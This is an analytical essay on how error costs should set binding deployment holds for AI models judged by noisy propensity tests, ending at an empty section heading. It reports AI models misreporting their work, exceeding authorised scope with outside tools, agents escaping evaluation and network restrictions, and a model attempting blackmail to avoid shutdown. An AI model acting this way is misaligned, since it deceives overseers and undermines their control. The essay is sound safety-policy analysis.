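# Error costs of binding deployment holds based on noisy measurements of AI propensities

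## Holding back a model because of how it behaves in tests

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before releasing it. Many of these tests measure capability, which is what the model is able to do, such as finding a security flaw in a program. Others measure propensity, which is how likely the model is to behave in a given way under given conditions. For example, a coding agent whose user has told it to leave the company's live database alone is probably still capable of deleting it if it has the right password. Its propensity to do so is how likely it is to delete the database when that is the quickest way to finish the job.

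A propensity test is an evaluation that estimates how often a model chooses an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving a user or exceeding its authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model that the company released in September 2026, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users; one of the deception tests involves a broken search tool. For the later GPT-6.2 models, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tested whether agents take destructive actions and whether they carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. ("Alignment" here means the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend.)

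Bad results in such tests can lead to a hold, a decision not to release a model or to postpone its release. A developer can make that decision case by case. Some people would prefer a binding trigger, a rule fixed in advance that requires the developer to act on a specified test result and leaves it no discretion at that point. Such a rule is attractive because a company that has spent heavily on a model and has competitors close behind has a strong incentive to dismiss a bad result.

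But an automatic rule inherits the errors of the test it relies on. The rule produces a false positive when it triggers a hold on a model that would have behaved acceptably in real use, and a false negative when it fails to trigger one for a model that behaves unacceptably in real use. Because both errors are defined by behaviour in real use, a hold can be a false positive even when the model clearly lied in the test, if it would hardly ever have lied to actual users.

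### Why a propensity result is harder to act on

A single success proves that a model has a capability. If a model has written a working exploit for a well-defended system even once, that is reason enough to worry about who will use it, however often it succeeds. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly. But when a model misbehaves once in a test, that shows only that it will sometimes misbehave under the conditions of that test. The people deciding whether to release it need to know how often it will misbehave with real users, which depends on how often those users create the same conditions.

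Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model exceeds its authorisation in 10% of tasks where an obstacle blocks the permitted route and in 0.1% of tasks without one. Testers interested in obstacles put one in half of their tasks, so they measure a rate of about 5%. If only one real task in a hundred contains such an obstacle, the rate in real use is about 0.2%. The model is the same in both cases and the scoring is correct, so the whole difference comes from how often the tasks contain obstacles.

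*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual way of measuring propensities. Researchers collect prompts that might bring out a tendency and report how often it appears as a single figure, so the result depends on the variety of situations in the collection. The paper also notes that such figures can confuse propensity with capability when the situations differ in difficulty. For example, a model that never disables a monitoring tool may be well behaved, or it may not have worked out how to disable it.

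The mixture of situations in alignment tests is often extreme by design. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes many of the best-known cases of misbehaviour as stress tests. In one of them, researchers at Anthropic gave a model access to a simulated company's emails. The model could learn from these that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail. Very few workplaces will present a model with that combination. CSIS still treats these results as early warnings, which is reasonable because a model with wider permissions and longer tasks will meet more situations that nobody planned. But the experiment cannot show how often a model would misbehave in deployment.

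Propensities differ from capabilities in another way that matters for anyone drawing a line. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, item response theory, the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace this with a product of two such curves for propensities:

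P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. Success is likely only when the tendency lies between the limits. The paper's example is risk aversion. An agent can choose a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, but a reckless agent picks the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10.

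The researchers pushed models from six families towards one or the other end of four such scales and measured the shift. Propensities estimated on one benchmark also predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which supports the idea that propensities can be measured at all. However, the four traits were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to make assertions about unfamiliar subjects, and the main datasets were easy multiple-choice questions. These test conditions are quite different from those in which an agent might deceive someone in the middle of a long task.

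### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due in October, largely because of its propensities. Citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human assistance.

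In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that its accounts included actions it had not performed. The model also had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking the user for permission, and Digital Trends reports that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

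Customers would also have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra handled complex tasks better than its predecessor and showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before the work is done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work. She said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. This is very close to the two-sided curve above, with persistence as the tendency, because an agent with too little persistence gives up and one with too much uses tools that it wasn't offered. It is unknown whether a single change in training produced both the gain and the fault. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause.

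According to Engadget, OpenAI will use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the underlying network that later training shapes into a product, for future generations of GPT-6, and will apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. The press described the hold as a cancelled release, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company keeps back because it needs more time to bring it up to standard.

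The pause followed two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In July, agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, another agent got past the network restrictions around a training run. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the September incident involved a different model. According to the public account, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests.

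That account gives no scores for either model, only the comparison "higher than its predecessor". The reports also give no cut-off, though Jain's "bar" implies that there was one, and no estimate of how often the tests wrongly flag or wrongly clear a model. Recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company posts its system cards, include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. So outsiders cannot tell by how much the model missed the bar, or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

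OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared seven weeks later, on 17 November. According to its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." OpenAI released both models, although this looks like a regression in honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. There may well be a good reason for the different outcome, such as a smaller regression or better behaviour on scope, but without a published cut-off nobody outside the company can check.

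Outside experts mostly welcomed the hold. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but objected that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem might not fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is slightly flawed because the carmaker knows that the brakes fail on the road, whereas Baronchelli conceded that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

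### What the frameworks attach to propensity findings

If OpenAI had a written rule for this case, it would belong in the company's safety framework, the public document that sets out which risks a developer tracks and what it will do about them. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is built around capabilities. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires matching safeguards for a model that reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in any of these. Two matters closer to propensity, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and the bypassing of safety mechanisms, are in a separate group of "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI considered these risks too poorly understood, or too hard to evaluate, to track in the same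 way. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credited the 2025 version with covering misalignment during internal use, but judged that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it left open how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

OpenAI has since decided that its Preparedness Framework no longer fits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. The replacement does not seem to have appeared yet, and the GPT-6.2 models of November were still assessed against the existing capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026 and has a heading for loss of control, is a separate document that sets out how the company's practices fit European and Californian law. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said that the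 Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

Stricter rules are starting to appear outside the main framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which sounds like a gate, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 Astra news broke, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It also suggests blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, though The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply to frontier reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

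A blocking evaluation is a binding trigger only if the developer sets the pass mark beforehand and cannot waive it. OpenAI describes a looser process for release decisions, which it says draw on "a much broader body of evidence than static eval scores alone", including observations from training and internal use. A propensity result therefore informs OpenAI's judgement about a release, but no published score requires OpenAI to hold a model back.

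In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The policy relies on written risk reports, which use propensity findings as evidence in an argument about risk, so here too the findings inform a judgement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework approaches misalignment through capability. Its "instrumental reasoning" levels concern whether a model is able to undermine human control. Mitigations such as monitoring are called for when a model reaches one of these levels, not when it chooses to misbehave often enough.

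The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such a hold. This voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to proceeding with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. A signatory could bind itself to a propensity score by writing one into its tiers, but the code neither requires this nor prescribes a score. Signatories must stop if they find overall that a risk is unacceptable.

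A developer that wanted a binding trigger for deception or overreach would therefore have to write most of it from scratch. The trigger would also depend on a measurement that OpenAI itself says may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in production. How should the developer write the trigger, given that it will sometimes stop a model that would have behaved acceptably and sometimes pass one that will misbehave?

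## How error costs set the threshold for a hold

When a model is ready for release, the developer has to decide whether to hold it without knowing if it will be acceptable in real use. Two of the four possible outcomes, holding an acceptable model and releasing an unacceptable one, are mistakes.

| | Model acceptable in real use | Model unacceptable in real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | False positive: cost C_FP | Correct hold: cost 0 |
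| **Developer releases** | Correct release: cost 0 | False negative: cost C_FN |

Only the difference within each column affects the decision, so the table sets the correct choice in each column to zero, even though a correct hold also has drawbacks. C_FP is how much worse it is to hold an acceptable model than to release it, for instance because customers go without a useful tool. C_FN is how much worse it is to release an unacceptable model than to hold it, for instance because an agent deletes a customer's database. The table simplifies by sorting models into acceptable and unacceptable, when in fact models misbehave at many different rates and someone has to decide what rate is unacceptable.

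Let p be the probability that the model is unacceptable. A hold is a mistake only if the model is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A release is a mistake only if the model is unacceptable, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Holding is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the developer does not have to estimate either one in dollars. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 5% if a mistaken release is 19 times as bad as a mistaken hold, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A developer who is 90% sure that a model is fine can therefore still be right to hold it.

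This derivation is not specific to AI models. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses a threshold of the same form to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of allocation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to releasing AI models, so that a model is deployed only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than C_FP / C_FN.

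### What a test result does to the probability

Before any test, p is simply the base rate. A test result changes it by an amount that depends on the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is unacceptable after the trigger has fired:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the trigger has stayed silent, the probability is

(1 − s) × b / ((1 − s) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b)).

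Suppose that 10% of the models that reach this stage are unacceptable, that a mistaken hold costs 1 and that a mistaken release costs 19, which puts the threshold for a hold at 5%. Without a test, the developer should hold every model, because 10% is above the threshold. Holding every model costs an average of 0.90 per model, because nine in ten holds are mistaken, while releasing every model costs an average of 1.90.

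Test A has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If 100 out of 1,000 models are unacceptable, the test flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 acceptable models. So 28% of the 250 flagged models are unacceptable, compared with 4% of the 750 that pass. Since 28% is above the threshold and 4% is below it, the developer should hold the models that fail and release the ones that pass. This policy costs 0.75 per model, of which 0.57 comes from the 30 mistaken releases and 0.18 from the 180 mistaken holds. Holding every model would cost somewhat more, at 0.90 per model.

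Test B has the same false-positive rate but a sensitivity of only 30%.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of unacceptable behaviour after a positive | 28% | 14.3% |
| Probability of unacceptable behaviour after a negative | 4% | 8.9% |
| Expected cost if the developer obeys the test | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Expected cost of holding every model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected cost of releasing every model | 1.90 | 1.90 |

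The probability stays above 5% whether a model passes or fails test B, so a pass is no reason to release. If the developer held only the models that failed, it would release 70 of the 100 unacceptable models and do worse than if it had skipped the test and held everything. This rule might still look strict from outside, because it would stop about one model in five.

A test this weak should not be the only basis for the decision, but its results may still be useful alongside other evidence. At this base rate, the developer should keep the hold until it has stronger evidence than a pass on test B, or look for an option between release and a hold.

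Kaur's version of the rule can be used to check whether passing a given test justifies release. The check uses the chance that an unacceptable model passes, divided by the chance that an acceptable one does. A pass justifies release only if this ratio is no higher than C_FP / C_FN divided by the odds, before testing, that the model is unacceptable. In the example those odds are 1 to 9, so the limit is 9/19, or 0.47. Test A's ratio is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, which is low enough. Test B's is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, which is too high.

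The check needs both error rates, and Kaur warns against reporting only how often a procedure draws out bad behaviour. If a procedure succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and also on 90% of safe ones, its results give no information about whether a model is safe.

### When a test should decide

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s to decide on treatment, which is their equivalent of the hold, since they can treat a healthy patient by mistake or leave a sick one untreated. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the single treatment threshold to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, covers when an imperfect test is worth doing. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, treat without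 testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two.

De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both limits. In the terms used here, the lower limit is

f × C_FP / (f × C_FP + s × C_FN)

and the upper limit is

(1 − f) × C_FP / ((1 − f) × C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN).

With the illustrative costs, the hold decision should depend on test A's result for any base rate between 1.5% and 12.3%. For test B the range is only 3.4% to 5.7%, so the decision should not depend on its result at a base rate of 10%. At 20%, it should not depend on even test A's result, because a model that passed would still have an 8.6% chance of being unacceptable.

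The tuberculosis research that de Rooij and colleagues review also shows that intuitive treatment thresholds can be much higher than calculated ones. Calculated thresholds are around 2–3%, yet most physicians say they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%. From the participants' own estimates of the harms, the researchers calculated a threshold of 2.8%, or 11.9% when they included cost and regret.

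One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about harm from a treatment they should not have given than about harm from a disease they failed to treat. If developers feel the same way about stopping a finished model, they will demand much stronger evidence for a hold than their own view of the costs justifies. That is a reason to write down the cost ratio before the results arrive. But de Rooij and colleagues do not conclude that the clinicians are simply wrong, because the calculation can leave out important factors, such as pressure on scarce resources.

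Another study in the review worked out thresholds from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable inpatient and 79.6% for a stable one. The doctors needed far less evidence when waiting was dangerous, which is consistent with the formula. By the same logic, a developer should need less evidence to hold an agent with access to live databases than to hold a chatbot that can only produce text.

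### When unacceptable models are rare

If only 2% of models are unacceptable, and test A and the costs are unchanged, then 20 of every 1,000 models are unacceptable and the trigger fires on 14 of them. It also fires on 196 of the 980 acceptable models. Of these 210 alarms, 196 are false, or 14 out of every 15.

The test is still useful, because a flagged model has a 6.7% chance of being unacceptable, which is above the 5% threshold for a hold. Holding only the flagged models has an average error cost of 0.31 per model, compared with 0.38 for releasing every model and 0.98 for holding every model. Because a mistaken release is 19 times as costly as a mistaken hold, stopping one unacceptable model justifies fourteen needless holds. If the ratio were below 14, the developer should release even the models that fail the test.

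A trigger like this would be hard to defend. A developer that tested ten models a year would hold about two of them and would wait an average of seven years for the first justified hold. Until then, every hold would look like a mistake to anyone who could see how the model really behaved, and pressure to loosen the rule would grow. A worthless test could produce the same record, so the developer could not tell from a few years of experience whether its trigger was working.

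### Where to put the cut-off

Most propensity tests produce a score, such as the share of runs in which the model misled the user, and someone has to choose the score that triggers a hold. *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* (McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein, 1975) explains that doctors can move a diagnostic test's cut-off to adjust its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test correctly clears) to suit their goals. A lower cut-off catches more unacceptable models but also stops more acceptable ones.

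To illustrate the trade-off numerically, suppose the scores of acceptable and unacceptable models follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to reproduce test A's error rates. The base rate is again 10%, and the costs are unchanged.

| Cut-off | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 53% | 0.98 |
| Test A | 20% | 70% | 0.75 |
| Low | 45% | 89% | 0.61 |
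| Very low | 70% | 97% | 0.69 |

Test A's cut-off is too lenient. Of the four cut-offs, the one with the lowest error cost stops nearly half of all acceptable models, but it is the better choice with a test this noisy and error costs of 19 to 1. In general, the best cut-off is the score at which the curve for unacceptable models is (1 − b) × C_FP / (b × C_FN) times as high as the curve for acceptable ones.

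The calculation also works backwards. Under the same assumptions, test A's cut-off would be the best one if a mistaken release were about seven times as bad as a mistaken hold. Anyone who knew a developer's cut-off, the error rates at that cut-off and the base rate could work out how heavily the developer weighed one mistake against the other. OpenAI published none of this information for GPT-6.1 Astra.

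Researchers have done both calculations for drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work (a Type I error). Rejecting a drug that works is a Type II error. For AI models, a Type I error corresponds to a mistaken release and a Type II error to a mistaken hold.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which Type I error rate would do patients the least harm overall. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and years lived with disability, and took that score as the harm per patient from rejecting a working drug. For approving a useless drug, they counted the harm from its side effects, which they set at 0.07 for every disease. They assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not.

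Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. The best Type I error rate for it was 27.9%, more than ten times the usual standard. The best rate was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 1.3% for diabetes and 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is too lax for the last two. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives best rates of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

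Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that, for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, the usual standard would suit a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. All 25 deadly diseases they analysed are more severe than that.

A single cut-off for every AI model would probably fit just as badly. But AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of public health data that the drug researchers used to estimate their costs, and even with those data the researchers had to use one figure for the side effects of all drugs. The FDA has not moved away from fixed error rates either. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the agency's new guidance on trials that use Bayes' rule still lists calibration to the Type I error rate first among its approaches to trial design.

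### When the costs or the error rates are uncertain

Nobody knows the true cost ratio for a hold, and people who try to estimate it will disagree, but often they don't have to settle the argument. At a 10% base rate, following test A's result has the lowest expected cost for any ratio between 2.6 and 24. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is five times as bad as a mistaken hold can therefore agree on the same trigger as someone who thinks it is twenty times as bad. The range for test B is only 6 to 10.3, so a weaker test leaves less room for disagreement. The kidney study, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, deals with the problem in a similar way by fixing seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reporting results across them.

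Break-even values can't resolve a disagreement between people whose cost ratios fall on either side of them, such as 20 and 100. Someone who considers a mistaken release 100 times as bad as a mistaken hold should hold every model at this base rate, including those that pass test A. A test would have to be much stronger to justify a release at that ratio. Kaur calculates that, with even prior odds and a ratio of 100, clearing a model would take 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%. If those rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would take 92,097 prompts.

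Error rates also have break-even values. With a false-positive rate of 20%, obeying a test costs less than holding everything only if the test's sensitivity is above 62%. Suppose the developer knows only that the sensitivity is between 50% and 80%. Obeying the test then costs between 0.56 and 1.13, and holding everything costs 0.90, so the range alone does not determine which option costs less.

The developer could average over the range of sensitivities. If every value is equally likely, the average sensitivity is 65%, the average cost of obeying the test is 0.845, and obeying it is slightly better. But the weights on those values are a guess, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose weights that favor release.

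A more cautious developer could use minimax, which selects the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. The worst-case cost is 1.13 for obeying the test and 0.90 for holding every model, so this developer should hold every model. But minimax can make evidence almost irrelevant. If the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst-case cost is 1 for holding every model, 5.7 for obeying test A, and 19 for releasing every model. A test would need a sensitivity of about 95% before this developer ever released a model.

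Minimax regret is a less severe criterion than minimax. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy the developer could have chosen knowing the true sensitivity. Obeying the test costs 0.23 more than holding everything if the sensitivity is 50%, and 0.34 less if it is 80%. The largest possible regret is therefore 0.23 for obeying the test and 0.34 for holding everything, so minimax regret favours obeying the test, which contradicts minimax. Lowering the bottom of the range from 50% to 40% would reverse this result.

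*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of methods for turning data into policy advice, credits the economist Charles Manski with separating decisions under uncertainty, where the data can determine the answer, from decisions under ambiguity, where the data can only narrow it to a range. Propensity tests involve both. Running a test ten thousand more times will give a very precise rate of misbehaviour under test, but it will not show how far that rate differs from the rate in real use.

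The theory offers limited help with ambiguity. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) describes a policymaker whose measurement may be off by up to a known limit. Once that limit exceeds about 1.25 times the measurement's standard error, infinitely many rules minimize the worst-case regret, so the criterion does not determine which to use. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) work through a hypothetical policy experiment and admit that applying the theory to it takes "some leaps of faith".

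When the false-positive rate is unknown, Kaur more modestly suggests using an upper bound and accepting that a clean result then counts for less. If test A's false-positive rate could be as high as 40%, a model that passes might have a 5.3% chance of being unacceptable, and the developer should hold it. When a decision depends on such a small change, measuring the test's error rates is a better use of resources than choosing between minimax and minimax regret.

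### Should the threshold decide by itself?

Many industries set limits on risk in advance. For example, in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI developers should do the same. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than on what the model can do.

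They see several advantages in fixed limits, including that a limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has estimated is acceptable. But they conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule, and such a rule would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

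In the example with rare faults, a model that fails test A has a 6.7% chance of being unacceptable if the base rate is 2%. A developer tempted to release the model could assume a base rate of 1.4% instead, which would lower the estimate to 4.7% and allow the release. Hardly anyone outside the company could show that the assumption was wrong.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capability evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates. A propensity trigger has less of this advantage because the measured rate depends so heavily on the tasks testers choose. Koessler and colleagues' case against strict rules is therefore at least as strong for propensities. But their point about motivated reasoning also applies, and it supports fixing the cost ratio in advance even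 if the hold does not depend on the test result alone.

They also treat the balance between false negatives and false positives as a value judgement made in setting the limit, and they would want a larger margin of safety the more serious and irreversible the harm. Some regulators go further than expected cost would require. Under the Dutch nuclear industry's limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Under the formula in this section, if a mistaken release did ten times as much damage, a 5% threshold would fall only tenfold, to about 0.5%. People who are especially averse to large disasters should therefore either set C_FN above the average damage or choose a lower threshold than the formula gives.

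Later work has mostly built on this paper. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capability evaluations do not necessarily replace estimates of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds. Even these can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for naming the biology benchmarks it will use without saying what accuracy would be concerning.

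Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come closest to quantifying the idea in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They use expected harm as the common unit for misuse risks, calculated as the number of attacks times the probability that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success. They found the evidence on biological risks too thin for an estimate. They produced estimates for cyberattacks, but they describe their parameter values as illustrative and state that the calculation does not determine release decisions. Even their starting point, an estimate of the worldwide damage from cybercrime, has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

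## What a mistaken hold and a mistaken release cost

In the worked example, a mistaken release cost 19 times as much as a mistaken hold. That ratio was invented, but real events give some idea of both costs. In 2026, AI companies delayed several models and training runs, and some of the companies described what the delays cost. That year, AI agents also broke into several organisations' systems, which shows some of the damage a badly behaved model can do.

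### Revenue and competitive lead

A held model earns little or nothing, and it has only a short time to make up the loss. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 share prospectus that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model has about six months before newer ones take over most of its sales, a six-week hold uses up almost a quarter of that time. The company's costs continue during a hold because it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, regardless of sales. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

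On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no specific incident prompted the decision. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

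The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much. Outsiders never saw the original start date, so they can't check how far it moved, and Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November. Its prospectus had already listed the delay, of "more than a month", among the risks to investors. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's announcement is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

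Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back finished models for longer. It had Mythos-class models, which are exceptionally good at finding security flaws, in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimated that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

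OpenAI paused training twice in three months. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not quantify the cost, but refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's new monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

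The second pause followed the training-run incident of 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which fits the restart date of 1 October in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

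None of these delays began with a propensity score. Among recent delays, only GPT-6.1 Astra's did. Anthropic held Mythos because of its capabilities and postponed its next training run as a precaution, while OpenAI stopped training because agents had got past its restrictions. These cases show what a delay costs, but not how often a hold based on a propensity score would stop an acceptable model.

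One stoppage in 2026 does look like a false alarm, though a government imposed it. In June the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Zvi's *AI #173*, the demonstration had only led Fable to find weaknesses that older models also found easily, and both Claude models were still offline a week later. The dispute was about misuse, so it also provides no evidence about propensity tests.

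### What customers and the public lose

When a developer holds a model, its customers keep using the old one, which may behave worse. Anthropic reported that Mythos took overeager or mistaken actions less often than any of its predecessors, as Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos*. A propensity trigger might still hold such a model, because a fixed cut-off isn't set relative to the previous model's behavior.

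As an invented example, suppose the old model exceeds its authorisation in 3 tasks out of 1,000 and the new one in 2. If customers give the developer's models ten million tasks during the hold, the hold causes 10,000 extra incidents. But Anthropic also warned that a more capable model's failures can be more dangerous, because people give it more important work and supervise it less. In this example, the new model's advantage disappears once its average incident is 1.5 times as harmful as the old model's.

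Delayed benefits are harder to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to greatly improve medicine and science and reduce poverty. If he is right, a needless hold on a very capable model harms people's health. But a late treatment would be hard to trace to a particular hold, and delaying one model by a few weeks may not delay a treatment by as long.

During a hold, some customers will go elsewhere. Anthropic has very strict filters against biological misuse, which also block a lot of harmless research, and Amodei complains that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to the biologists this annoys. The filters block single requests, but a hold gives rivals a similar opportunity. If a rival tests its models less carefully, the hold may move work from one risky model to another. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*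 (Askayo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic expected that many other companies might have Mythos-class models within 6–12 months and might release them without similar safeguards.

### Harm from a mistaken release

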